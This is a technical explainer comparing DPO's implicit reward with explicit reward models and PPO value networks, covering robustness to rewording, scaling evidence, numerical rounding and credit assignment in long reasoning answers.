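| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| *Average of the three reworded versions* | *66.5%* | *60.2%* |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH, mathematics | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
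| *Average of mathematics and code* | *62.1%* | *72.0%* |

The explicit reward model was more accurate on all four versions of UltraFeedback. On the original and the paraphrased answers, it did better in all 18 comparisons (six models with three random seeds each). Each accuracy was measured on only 200 pairs, so it has a sampling error of about 3 points, which the reported variation between seeds doesn't include. But a gap of more than 10 points in every model is unlikely to be chance.

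It is less clear whether rewording caused the gap. Paraphrasing lowered the explicit reward model's accuracy by 6.5 points and the implicit reward's by 6.7, so the gap hardly changed. Translation lowered the explicit model's accuracy by about 10 points and the implicit reward's by only about 3, so the gap narrowed. It may have narrowed partly because the implicit reward had less accuracy to lose. Paraphrasing removed about half of the implicit reward's advantage over the 50 percent expected from guessing, and about a quarter of the explicit model's, but translation still removed a larger share of the explicit model's advantage.

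Razin and colleagues argue that the original test also tests new wording, because its answers resemble the training answers in kind but use different words. That is reasonable, and it would explain why the gap is there from the start. It also means we can't tell from the table whether the gap comes from sensitivity to wording or from some more general weakness.

A further experiment supports their explanation more strongly. They trained the same six models on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, and both kinds of reward model reached 97 percent on held-out pairs. On the mathematics pairs in RewardBench, which pose similar problems with solutions written differently, the explicit models scored 98.8 percent and the implicit rewards 51.5 percent. The implicit rewards had scored higher on these pairs, at 73.7 percent, after training on general chat. A score of 98.8 percent from such small models makes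 it likely that the correct and incorrect solutions also differ in some easily recognised way, so the explicit models may not have been checking the mathematics either. Still, only the explicit models learned something that carried over to differently written solutions.

### The reversal on mathematics and code

After training on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward was more accurate than the explicit reward model on mathematics and code, by an average of 10 points. Razin and colleagues have no explanation for this and leave it to later work. Their account predicts that explicit reward models have no special advantage when the subject changes, but it doesn't predict that they do worse.

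The implicit reward's advantage isn't consistent across studies. Lin and colleagues also tested their Gemma-2B models on RewardBench, whose reasoning category covers mathematics and code. In that category, the explicit reward model scored higher than the implicit reward after training on UltraFeedback (83.0 to 71.7 percent) and HH-RLHF (70.3 to 65.0 percent), but the implicit reward scored higher after training on Chatbot Arena (73.6 to 62.0 percent).

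The amount of training data might account for this. Lin and colleagues used roughly 100,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, about fifty times as many as Razin and colleagues used. Chatbot Arena, the smallest of Lin and colleagues' three training datasets, had 22,000 pairs. The implicit reward did better on reasoning than the separate reward model after training on the smaller datasets and worse after training on the larger ones. But the datasets also differ in content, and the two studies used different models and training settings, so this is only a guess. An experiment that varied the number of pairs from a single dataset would settle the question.

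The amount of training data may also explain why the two studies found different gaps on familiar data. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the explicit model's lead averaged 10.6 points for Razin and colleagues and only about 1.7 for Lin and colleagues. If the implicit reward has to learn about synonyms separately, it should need more examples to reach a given accuracy, so a large dataset should close much of the gap.

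Some theory also suggests that the implicit reward needs more data. Razin and colleagues report that *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) constructs a case in which an explicit reward model reaches a given accuracy from fewer samples than an implicit one. The result requires unusual forms of reward model and an estimation method designed for one particular true reward, so it proves that such a gap is possible but doesn't establish its size for ordinary language models.

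### Does the implicit reward suffer from having to generate answers?

Before Razin and colleagues proposed their explanation, other researchers had suggested a different one. An explicit reward model only has to recognise good answers, while the implicit reward comes from a model that is also trained to write them, which is often much harder. If the implicit reward could rank answers only as well as its policy could write them, it would be less accurate than an explicit reward model on hard tasks.

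Razin and colleagues prove that a policy's implicit reward can rank answers accurately even if the policy rarely writes a correct one. They construct a policy by multiplying a reference model's probability of every correct answer by e^{δ/β}, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The policy's implicit reward is exactly δ higher for every correct answer than for every incorrect one, so it ranks them all perfectly. Yet the policy is at most e^{δ/β} times as likely as the reference model to write a correct answer. With β = 0.1 and a margin δ of 1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the new policy does so at most about once in 45 million. A correct ranking needs only a positive margin, so the improvement could be far smaller.

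This policy exists in theory, but training might not produce anything like it. To check, the researchers used a task in which a correct answer is easy to recognize but hard to generate: finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network of points that visits each point once and returns to the start. Anyone can check a proposed route by following its links, but no known method for finding one stays fast as networks grow. The researchers trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid and one invalid route.

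On 200 new networks, the implicit reward picked the valid route 99.3 percent of the time and the explicit reward model 98.0 percent. When the researchers asked the DPO-trained policy to write a route for each training and test network, none of its routes were valid. With only one attempt per network, its true success rate may not have been exactly zero, but it was clearly far below 99 percent.

The experiment shows that an implicit reward can recognise good answers even when the model can't generate them. It doesn't show that using one model to both generate and rank answers is harmless in every task, since a network of ten points has little in common with an open-ended question. The difficulty of generation might still affect how well DPO-trained policies perform, even if it doesn't affect how accurately they rank.

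Razin and colleagues tested two more explanations on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The implicit reward uses the network's representation at every token, even partway through an answer, when the meaning may still be unclear. So they trained an explicit reward model on the average of these representations. The implicit reward also subtracts the reference model's log-probability, so they trained a version without it. Neither change altered the overall pattern.

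A third type of reward model prompts the language model with a question and an answer to judge whether the answer is correct, and takes the probability of "Yes" as the score. Like the implicit reward, it uses the table of token lists W, but it always uses the probability of the same token, however the answer is worded. Trained on the same UltraFeedback pairs, it scored 71.4 percent on the original answers and 66.6 percent on the reworded ones, much closer to the explicit reward model than to the implicit reward. So next-token probabilities can make a good reward, and the implicit reward's weakness seems to come from using the probabilities of the answer's own words.

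### An audit of published reward models

Explicit reward models are sensitive to wording too. *Reward Auditor* tested 26 published reward models on chat comparisons. It altered the prompts in five ways, such as adding typing errors, and the answers in five others, such as replacing words with synonyms. For each pair it calculated the model's confidence in the chosen answer (the logistic function of the margin), then tested whether the alteration had lowered confidence on average. Among the 21 explicit reward models with a linear output layer, synonyms caused a statistically significant loss of confidence in 17, and translation did in 18.

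The only model that the audit clearly labels as DPO-based, the 13-billion-parameter tulu-2-dpo-13b, had no significant loss under any of the ten alterations, which is the reverse of what the controlled experiments would suggest. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, which the paper marks with a symbol that its key doesn't explain, had significant losses under all five alterations to the answers, including some of the largest in the audit. If it is also DPO-based, the two models are near opposite ends of the audit's results.

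I would put more weight on the controlled experiments, because the published models differ in their training data, size and starting network as well as in how they compute the reward. Also, if a model barely distinguished the original answers, its confidence could not fall much. Still, given the audit, I would not treat an explicit reward model as robust just because it beats an implicit one.

### What ranking accuracy doesn't measure

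Two reward models can have the same accuracy and very different margins. This matters for reinforcement learning because a policy has little to learn from when all its answers get nearly the same reward. Razin and colleagues compared the average margins, dividing by the standard deviation of each model's rewards to put them on a common scale. After training on UltraFeedback, the average margin on the original test was 1.01 for the explicit models and 0.81 for the implicit rewards. On mathematics and code, it was 0.81 for the explicit models and 0.73 for the implicit rewards, so the explicit models had wider margins even where they were less accurate.

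Accuracy also counts every pair equally, so a reward model can score well even if it badly overrates one rare kind of answer. But training a policy against that model, or using it to pick the best of many samples, would favour those answers.

*Reward Auditor* tested whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of policies trained with it. It trained two policies with each of ten reward models, one on clean data and one on altered data, and GPT-5 compared their answers. The change in a reward model's accuracy under the alterations correlated at only −0.26 with the win rate of the policy trained on altered data, which isn't statistically significant. The measure of lost confidence correlated at −0.88. With ten reward models, the first result can't rule out a moderate relationship. The second probably overstates the relationship, because the researchers deliberately chose five models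 with a low risk of losing confidence and five with a high one.

GPT-4 chose the preferred answers in UltraFeedback, so accuracy on that dataset measures agreement with GPT-4, including any bias it has toward long answers. A reward model that corrected such a bias would score worse.

Ranking accuracy tests only the total reward of a finished answer, which is its most important limitation for credit assignment. The three policies in the earlier two-token example divide the credit differently, but all rank AC above BD, so each would score perfectly on that pair.

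## Does the implicit reward become noisier as models grow?

The controlled comparisons of implicit and explicit rewards used models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Developers have applied DPO to models of about 400 billion parameters, where the implicit reward might be too noisy even if it is accurate enough at 8 billion.

The claim is testable only if we say what stays fixed. Suppose we train a small and a large model from the same family on the same preference pairs, with the same β, and use both to score the same held-out answers. The claim then means that the larger model's implicit margins contain more error relative to their spread. We have to measure error relative to spread because doubling every margin would double the error without changing any ranking.

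### Where the claim comes from

The closest published statement seems to be in Srivastava and Aggarwal's *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025). They argue that a log-ratio has no upper limit, whereas an explicit reward model usually keeps its scores within a range such as −3 to 3. When a label is wrong, DPO can therefore keep raising the implicit reward of the worse answer. They call this weakness the main barrier to replacing PPO in "large-scale, noisy data regimes".

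"Large-scale" describes the data here. The argument doesn't depend on parameter count, since the log-ratio of a 1-billion-parameter model is also unbounded. It also overstates the contrast with explicit reward models, because their standard linear output layer doesn't limit scores either. Elsewhere in the survey, Srivastava and Aggarwal describe DPO and its variants as increasingly attractive for aligning models at large scale.

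Another survey, *LLM Post-Training* (2025), argues that DPO loses the advantage of each step because it treats whole answers uniformly, but that would be true at any model size. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) lists the scalability of the implicit reward as an open challenge. It cites two studies there, and the largest models in one of them, the comparison by Lin and colleagues, had 7 billion parameters. So the claim looks more like an inference from DPO's general weaknesses than a finding about very large models.

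### What else grows with the model

Larger models often write longer answers, and errors on individual tokens add up over the length of an answer. Large projects also tend to have more preference pairs, which reduces random variation, but they often get those pairs from AI labelers. Srivastava and Aggarwal treat human errors as random, so these average out as the dataset grows. They treat an AI labeler's bias toward long or confident answers as systematic, so it remains however many pairs are added. This contrast is idealized, since human labelers have shared biases too. Still, a project that switches to AI labels when it moves to a larger model could end up with a more biased reward for reasons unrelated to parameter count.

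Preference pairs can become harder to tell apart as models grow, because developers often use a model's own wrong answers as the rejected ones, and a better model makes subtler mistakes. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters with DPO to write code. The chosen answers were always GPT-4o solutions that had passed tests, while the rejected answers came either from the model being trained or from a smaller one. Rejected answers from smaller models produced the better policy in all 18 combinations. Cai and colleagues suggest that a model's own failures can be nearly correct answers to which the reference model already assigns high probability, which leaves DPO little to contrast. If every model trains on its own mistakes, the largest one may therefore get the least informative dataset, and anyone comparing sizes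 would wrongly attribute the effect of the data to parameter count.

### Fitting the labels too closely

Size itself could add noise by letting a model fit a small preference set more completely, including its wrong labels. No finite margin minimizes the loss on a pair with a single label, so a model that fits such pairs more closely gives them larger margins, some in the wrong direction. This error is random because it depends on which labels the annotators happened to give.

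Even a small model could probably memorize the preference labels. With 60,000 preference pairs, a 1-billion-parameter model has about 17,000 parameters per pair, and a 405-billion-parameter model has nearly 7 million. Size might instead change how quickly a model memorizes the labels.

To test this mechanism directly, we could flip a known share of the preference labels at random, then train models of several sizes on the data, with several random seeds for each size. We could then count how many of the flipped pairs each model learns to rank in the flipped order. If larger models learned more of them, and their margins on held-out pairs varied more between seeds, that would support the mechanism.

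The existing evidence is indirect. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), an overview of how alignment problems change with model size, cites a study of models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters in which the larger models were more susceptible to poisoned training data. That fits the mechanism, but poisoned examples usually share a pattern that an attacker chose, which makes them easier to learn than scattered labeling mistakes.

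### Rounding in 16-bit arithmetic

Many large models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 16 and 32 it can represent only multiples of 0.125. DPO often changes a token's logit by less than 0.125.

Suppose training raises the logits of two tokens by 0.01 each. For simplicity, assume the rest of the softmax calculation is exact and the same in both models, so each token's true log-ratio is also 0.01.

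| Token | Reference logit | Policy logit | Reference, rounded | Policy, rounded | Computed log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20.21 | 20.22 | 20.25 | 20.25 | 0 |
| Second | 20.31 | 20.32 | 20.25 | 20.375 | 0.125 |

The change in the first token disappears, and the change in the second looks more than twelve times too large.

In the earlier example of a 2,000-token answer, every token becomes 1 percent more likely. If the logits all lie between 16 and 32 and fall at random between the representable values, about 8 percent of the tokens get a log-ratio of 0.125 and the rest get zero. The expected total is still about 20, with a standard deviation of 1.5. At β = 0.1, the answer's implicit reward is 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.15. That is accurate enough to rank most pairs, but the individual token rewards are useless, so rounding could ruin credit assignment long before it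 had much effect on ranking accuracy.

Adding up the log-probabilities in bfloat16 would be much worse, because the format can represent only multiples of 8 near −1,386, the log-probability in the original 2,000-token example. Computing the logits and the sum in 32-bit arithmetic avoids both problems, because the spacing between representable numbers near 20 is then about 0.000002. It doesn't undo rounding in the network's earlier layers.

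None of this depends directly on parameter count. Rounding could still matter more in larger models, because they usually have more layers in which errors can build up. Developers may also train them with lower learning rates, which would shrink the true log-ratios but not the rounding error. Both suggestions are conjecture, but anyone with the policy and reference models could test them by computing the same log-ratios in 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic at several model sizes.

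### Different experts in two passes

Many of the largest models, such as the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, use a mixture of experts. Their layers contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. If two experts have nearly equal router scores, a tiny change in those scores can swap one for the other and make the token's probability jump.

Changes in expert routing can distort the implicit reward in two ways. First, a DPO update may change which experts the router chooses for a token unrelated to the preference labels. The log-ratio is then wrong as a reward, even though it describes the policy correctly. The second distortion is purely numerical error. The same model may choose different experts when it processes the same text twice, because of rounding or because the other inputs in the batch differ.

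We can measure the numerical part of the noise by using one model as both policy and reference model and running it twice on the same answers. Every log-ratio should be zero, so any other value is numerical noise from rounding and routing together. If we then force the second pass to reuse the first pass's experts, the amount by which the noise falls would be the part that comes from routing.

The idea that routing among experts explains a decline with size is also conjecture, and it can't apply to every large model. *LLM Post-Training* lists Meta's 405-billion-parameter model and NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter model as single networks without experts.

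### A few surprising tokens

Larger models are better at predicting text, so they give more tokens a probability close to 1. A token with a reference probability of 0.99 can gain at most 0.01 in log-probability, while a token with a reference probability of 0.0001 can gain up to 9.2. In larger models, therefore, the total may come to depend on a few tokens to which the reference model gave low probability.

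Errors would cancel less if the log-ratio were concentrated in fewer tokens. Suppose an answer has a log-ratio of 20, spread evenly over 1,000 tokens, and each token has an independent error with a standard deviation half the size of its log-ratio. The total then has a standard error of about 0.3. If the same 20 were spread evenly over five tokens, the standard error would be about 4.5.

Researchers have observed such concentration, but they have not observed it growing with model size. Im and colleagues, for example, found outlier tokens. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* describes experiments by Liu and colleagues in which a very weak KL penalty led DPO models to assign drastically different probabilities to a small set of tokens, with catastrophic results for the models' answers. It would be easy to check whether the top 1 percent of tokens account for more of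 the total in larger models.

Even then, concentrating the reward on a few tokens would be a problem only if they were the wrong tokens. In the solution with the dropped minus sign, we want a few tokens to account for most of the reward.

### Ranking accuracy from 7 to 72 billion parameters

The main argument against the claim is that larger models represent text better. They recognize more factual errors and rely less on superficial cues, so they should learn more from the same preference pairs.

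*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced RewardBench, measured the implicit reward's accuracy in two model families at three sizes each. It treats the training data as fixed within each family. The overall score also includes some older preference datasets at half weight.

| Model | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Older datasets |
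|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | 71.7 | 97.5 | 56.1 | 73.3 | 71.8 | 47.7 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 13B | 73.4 | 95.8 | 58.3 | 78.2 | 73.2 | 49.5 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 70B | 76.1 | 97.5 | 60.5 | 83.9 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Qwen1.5-Chat 7B | 68.7 | 53.6 | 69.1 | 74.8 | 90.4 | 42.9 |
| Qwen1.5-Chat 14B | 69.8 | 57.3 | 70.2 | 76.3 | 89.6 | 41.2 |
| Qwen1.5-Chat 72B | 68.2 | 62.3 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 85.5 | 42.3 |

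Given the number of test pairs, the difference between two overall scores has a sampling error of about 1 point, so the 4.4-point gain from the smallest to the largest Tülu model is unlikely to be chance. More than half of that gain comes from safety. For comparison, explicit reward models in the early work on Reddit summaries improved with each doubling in size at a rate that would give a gain of about 6 percent for a tenfold increase.

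The Qwen models show no such trend. Their overall scores are flat within the sampling error, but the largest model scored almost 9 points higher than the smallest on ordinary chat and almost 5 points lower on reasoning, a drop several times its sampling error. Lambert and colleagues suggest that the test data may be too unlike what these models trained on. They write in a table caption that scaling DPO reward models brings clear improvements, but this is true of only one of the two families.

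The paper also reports that DPO models have a higher variance in performance, which refers to how unevenly different DPO models perform across datasets. This shouldn't be mistaken for evidence of random error within one model's reward, or evidence that such error grows with size.

These scores are from 2024, and both families are now several generations old. In October 2026, Canale noted that many studies of how alignment changes with scale still stop at 70 billion parameters.

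An implicit reward can also improve with size and still fall further behind an explicit one. At the time, the top model on RewardBench was an explicit reward model with 8 billion parameters, which scored 89.0, well above the 70-billion-parameter Tülu model. But the explicit model started from a newer language model and used different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of reward.

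*A Long Way to Go* (2023) made a closer comparison with models of mostly 7 billion parameters. The implicit reward's accuracy on three datasets was 78, 62 and 57 percent, compared with 80, 70 and 62 percent for the explicit reward model. Using an explicit reward model with 13 billion parameters helped only a little.

The analysis by Razin and colleagues suggests why the gap might widen as models grow. Better representations feed directly into an explicit score, whereas the implicit reward also depends on the exact words of the answer. Testing this would require training both kinds of reward on the same pairs at each model size.

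### Over-optimization at three sizes

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied what happens when DPO moves a policy too far from its reference model. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β. They then used GPT-4 to compare the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

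As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, the win rate first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, a good fit was

$$\text{win rate} \approx d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = e^{a/b − 1}. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had found the same form for reinforcement learning against explicit reward models, with constants that changed smoothly with the reward model's size.

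The smallest model did worst, moving much further from its reference model at the same settings, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to over-optimization, and with IPO it showed little or none. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the implicit reward became noisier as models grow, although win rates measure error in the implicit reward only indirectly.

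Rafailov and colleagues also tested how well length predicts the implicit reward. They had each model write summaries for new posts, then fitted a line to predict a summary's log-ratio from its length. Length explained much more of the variation for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones. They suggest that models with limited capacity rely on simple features. If so, at least one systematic bias, the dependence on length, shrinks as models grow, though the evidence covers only this range of sizes and a task with very short answers.

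With a weak KL constraint, the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after about a quarter of the dataset and then got worse. The decline began before the models had seen any pair twice, so memorizing wrong labels through repeated exposure can't explain it.

### Why a good policy doesn't show an accurate reward

Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?* reported that DPO had worked on a 70-billion-parameter model, and developers have since used it on much larger ones. Success here means that the policy writes good answers, which doesn't settle whether the implicit reward becomes noisier as models grow.

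Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relation between the implicit reward's ranking accuracy and the policy's win rate across their DPO models. IPO models showed a weak relation, but only because the larger models were better at both. The relation disappeared among models of the same size.

A policy's win rate depends on the answers it often writes. Answers it would write once in a million attempts hardly affect the win rate, whatever their implicit rewards, but a reward model may have to score such answers when they come from a person or another model. A policy can also win more comparisons by learning to write more clearly, even if its implicit reward still doesn't distinguish a correct proof from an equally clear one with a mistake.

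Developers also choose the best of several training runs by looking at the policy's answers. This favors good policies but does little to remove errors in the implicit reward that don't affect those answers.

### DPO in models above 100 billion parameters

*LLM Post-Training* reports that Meta used DPO to train its 405-billion-parameter Llama model, Nous used it for a model of the same size, and NVIDIA combined it with RPO, another preference method, for a 340-billion-parameter model. The largest version of Tülu 3, also trained with DPO, has 405 billion parameters.

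Meta modified DPO for Llama 3, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. It left special tokens, such as those that mark the end of an answer, out of the loss. These tokens appear in both the chosen and the rejected answer, so ordinary DPO raises the probability of the same token in one and lowers it in the other. Meta also added a term that rewards the policy for keeping the chosen answer likely, which works against likelihood displacement.

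Likelihood displacement also occurs in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and the conflict over special tokens doesn't depend on model size, so these changes don't prove that DPO breaks down at large sizes.

The changes do matter when such a model's log-ratios are used as a reward. With the added term, an answer's probability can rise through imitation as well as through people's preferences, so the log-ratio no longer has the exact meaning the derivation gave it. The special tokens' log-ratios aren't trained directly but can still drift as the shared parameters change, so it would make sense to leave them out of the sum.

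### Beyond 72 billion parameters

None of the studies above measured the implicit reward's accuracy in a model with more than 72 billion parameters. The favorable trend from Pythia and Tülu may not continue in larger models. Canale points out that when a quantity is the sum of several power laws, the one that grows fastest eventually dominates, even if it is too small to notice in small models.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the error in the implicit reward has two parts: error from poor representations, which falls with the square root of model size, and numerical error, which rises with the square root of model size.

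| Parameters | Error from representations | Numerical error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 70 billion | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| 700 billion | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The implicit reward's error could fall by more than half between 7 and 70 billion parameters and then be higher again at 700 billion. There is no evidence that real errors behave this way, but results up to 70 billion parameters can't rule it out.

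The missing measurement could be made with existing methods. Cai and colleagues already trained four sizes of one model family with DPO, using the same prompts and chosen answers. Their published scores are for the policies' answers, but anyone with the trained models and their reference models could compute implicit rewards on a common set of held-out pairs. Adding an explicit reward model at each size, several random seeds and a model of several hundred billion parameters would test the claim directly.

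## How does a value network assign credit, and how accurate is it?

A value network is trained to estimate the expected reward from each point in an answer, which is the estimate required for credit assignment. DPO's implicit reward yields such estimates only as a by-product of ranking finished answers. The disadvantage of omitting a value network, as DPO does, depends on how accurate the network's estimates would be, and in long reasoning they have often been poor.

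### Training on the policy's own answers

Developers usually build a value network from the fine-tuned language model or the reward model, with a linear layer that outputs one number at every token. Each round of PPO updates both the policy and the value network, using the policy's latest scored answers. Kazemnejad and colleagues give the network's loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_V(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \frac{1}{2}\big(\hat V_\phi(s_t) - G_t\big)^2\right]$$

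where G_t is the reward that the answer actually earned from position t onward.

When only the finished answer earns a reward, G_t is the same at every position. In the 2,000-token solution with the dropped minus sign, every token has a target of 0, including the 750 tokens before the mistake. The network may still predict more than 0 for some of them, because squared error is lowest when it predicts the average target across answers that reach a similar point. If 70 percent of those answers end up correct, the best prediction is 0.7.

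Two long answers rarely share more than their opening words, so the value network has to generalize from similar answers, just as DPO has to generalize across preference pairs. Its labels are no more fine-grained than DPO's. The chance of success it has to predict from a given point also changes as the policy improves.

### Blending one-step errors

Once the network has a value for each position, the one-step error of a token is

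$$\delta_t = r_t + \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

This is the token's immediate reward plus the change in predicted value. If the predictions were exact, it would equal the token's advantage. Since they aren't, PPO normally combines the errors of several tokens, using a method that Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) introduced in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*:

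$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much later errors count. The general formula also discounts future rewards, but language model training usually leaves out the discount.

Suppose an answer has four tokens, the value network predicts values of 0.5, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 before each token in turn, and the answer is wrong, so its reward is 0.

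| Token | Value before | Value after | One-step error | Advantage, λ = 0.5 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.125 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.45 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

At λ = 0, the advantages are the one-step errors, and the second token stands out. At λ = 0.5, that token's advantage is −0.4 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × (−0.2) = −0.45. At λ = 1, the later predictions cancel, so each advantage is the final reward minus the value before the token.

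At λ = 1, the first token gets an advantage of −0.5 even though it improved the answer's chance of success. This error averages out over many answers. If the true chance of success after the first token is 0.6, the token's advantage is +0.5 in 60 percent of answers and −0.5 in the rest, which averages to 0.1. An exact value network with λ = 0 gives 0.1 for every answer, whereas at λ = 1 the advantage in a single answer has a standard deviation of 0.49, so it takes about 100 answers to estimate the average to within 0.05.

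The drawback of a low λ is bias. Suppose the network still predicts 0.6 after the second token, despite the mistake. The one-step errors of the second and third tokens become 0 and −0.4, so the third token is penalized for the second token's mistake. More answers won't correct this while the network keeps making the same wrong prediction. At λ = 1 the second token still gets −0.6, because its advantage depends only on the outcome and the prediction made before it.

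With exact values, the average policy update is the same for every λ, and only the noise in the update differs. Good credit assignment therefore mainly lets a policy learn from fewer answers.

### How this differs from an implicit token reward

At the optimum, a token's implicit reward is r(s_t, a_t) + V\*(s_{t+1}) − V\*(s_t), which has the same form as the one-step error. In both cases, the intermediate values cancel when summed over a whole answer, leaving the final reward minus the starting value. *OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes this total as a credit budget that a method has to distribute over the tokens. In the four-token example, the budget is −0.5.

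PPO fits its value network to the current policy's recent answers. DPO fits V\*, the value function of the optimal policy for the penalised objective, only indirectly. The log-ratios imply it after training on comparisons collected in advance, often between answers that other models wrote.

If a value network misjudges the middle of an answer, it moves credit between tokens, but the totals for two answers to the same prompt still differ by exactly the difference in their final rewards. DPO has no observed reward to determine the total, so errors in the log-ratios can also reverse the ranking of the answers. To get this advantage, PPO needs a reward model or checking program to score every answer, and its totals are only as accurate as those scores.

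### Checking the predictions against sampled continuations

We can measure the true value of a partly written answer by letting the policy finish it many times. Kazemnejad and colleagues did this for PPO-trained models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, on math problems with solutions of at most 1,024 tokens. They sampled 256 continuations from each step and used the share that ended correctly as the value, with a standard error of at most 0.03.

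On competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter value network was within 0.05 of the measured value only 65 percent of the time at its best, and less often earlier in training. It often gave high values to positions from which the policy nearly always failed, and low values to promising ones. When Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same point, the network gave the best one the highest value little more often than chance (20 percent) for most of training. Its errors also grew toward the end of a solution. They suspect that the network memorizes early steps, which resemble its training data, and generalizes badly to the more varied later ones.

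The value networks looked accurate on the standard measure, explained variance. They scored 0.7 to 0.9, meaning that their predictions accounted for most of the variation in the true values. But a network could probably score well just by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help it choose between two steps in the same solution. The five-step test is also harsh, because most steps hardly change the chance of success, and even 256 continuations are too few to rank two nearly tied steps reliably.

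Kazemnejad and colleagues' method, VinePPO, replaces the value network with nine sampled continuations from each step. Its estimates were within 0.05 of the measured value 70 to 90 percent of the time. For a position with an even chance of success, an estimate from nine samples has a standard error of 0.17, so the accuracy is probably this high because many positions are almost certain to succeed or fail.

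VinePPO and PPO differed only in their value estimates, so comparing them shows how much PPO's poor estimates slowed training. VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy with 9 times fewer updates for the smaller model and 2.8 times fewer for the larger one. Each update took longer (380 seconds instead of 80 for the smaller model, and 583 instead of 312 for the larger), but total training time still fell by factors of 3.0 and 1.5.

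The time savings may not extend to very long answers. A solution ten times as long has about ten times as many steps, and each continuation is also about ten times as long, so sampling from every step would take roughly a hundred times as many tokens.

Sampling also fails when the policy never succeeds. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find paths through graphs that were too hard for it. Every continuation failed, so every step had an advantage of zero and the model learned nothing. Adding easier graphs to the training data solved the problem without changing the algorithm. A value network would not have helped, since it would have had only zero rewards to learn from.

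### Why long answers make PPO collapse

Reasoning models write much longer answers than those in the VinePPO tests. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) applied PPO to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had learned to reason at length. Soon after PPO training began, the model's answers became much shorter and its accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition fell. The researchers traced this to two faults in the value estimates.

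The first comes from starting the value network as a copy of a reward model. A reward model learns to score only complete answers, and it tends to give lower scores at earlier tokens, where the answer is incomplete. The copied network therefore predicts a rising value as an answer gets longer, whatever the policy writes. This makes the one-step errors too high, and the excess accumulates most for early tokens, which have the most errors after them. As a result, PPO favours early tokens over late ones, and the answers get shorter.

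The other fault is that the final reward counts for less the further a token is from the end of the answer. At λ = 0.95, a common default, the last one-step error has a weight of 0.95^100, or about 0.006, for a token 100 places earlier. In the solution with the dropped minus sign, the mistake is more than 1,200 tokens from the end, so the weight is below 10^-26. The mistake can be penalized only if the value network's prediction falls in response to it. If the same λ sets the network's training targets, the network learns at that point almost entirely from its own later predictions.

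Yuan and colleagues made two changes to PPO and called the result VC-PPO. Before training the policy, they froze it and trained the value network on the final rewards of the policy's answers. They also used λ = 1 for the value network's targets throughout, but kept a lower λ for the policy's advantages. With a context limit of about 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO scored 5.6 percent on AIME and VC-PPO scored 41.9 percent. The paper's headline rise from 5.6 to 49.0 percent also includes the effect of doubling the context limit.

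The best λ for the policy was below 1:

| λ for the policy | AIME score |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1.00 | 29.4% |

This is indirect evidence that the value network had learned something useful. At λ = 0.95 or 0.99, the final reward has almost no direct effect on the credit given to tokens thousands of places earlier, so any useful signal about those tokens must come from the network's predictions. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that λ = 1 worked best. But their answers were much shorter, so there was less variance to remove, and their value networks hadn't been trained in advance.

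Yuan and colleagues also argue that training the value function with a different λ from the policy's adds no bias to the policy's update. This is true when the policy's advantages are computed with λ = 1, but at lower values they include the value network's predictions for later positions, and errors in those predictions can bias the update.

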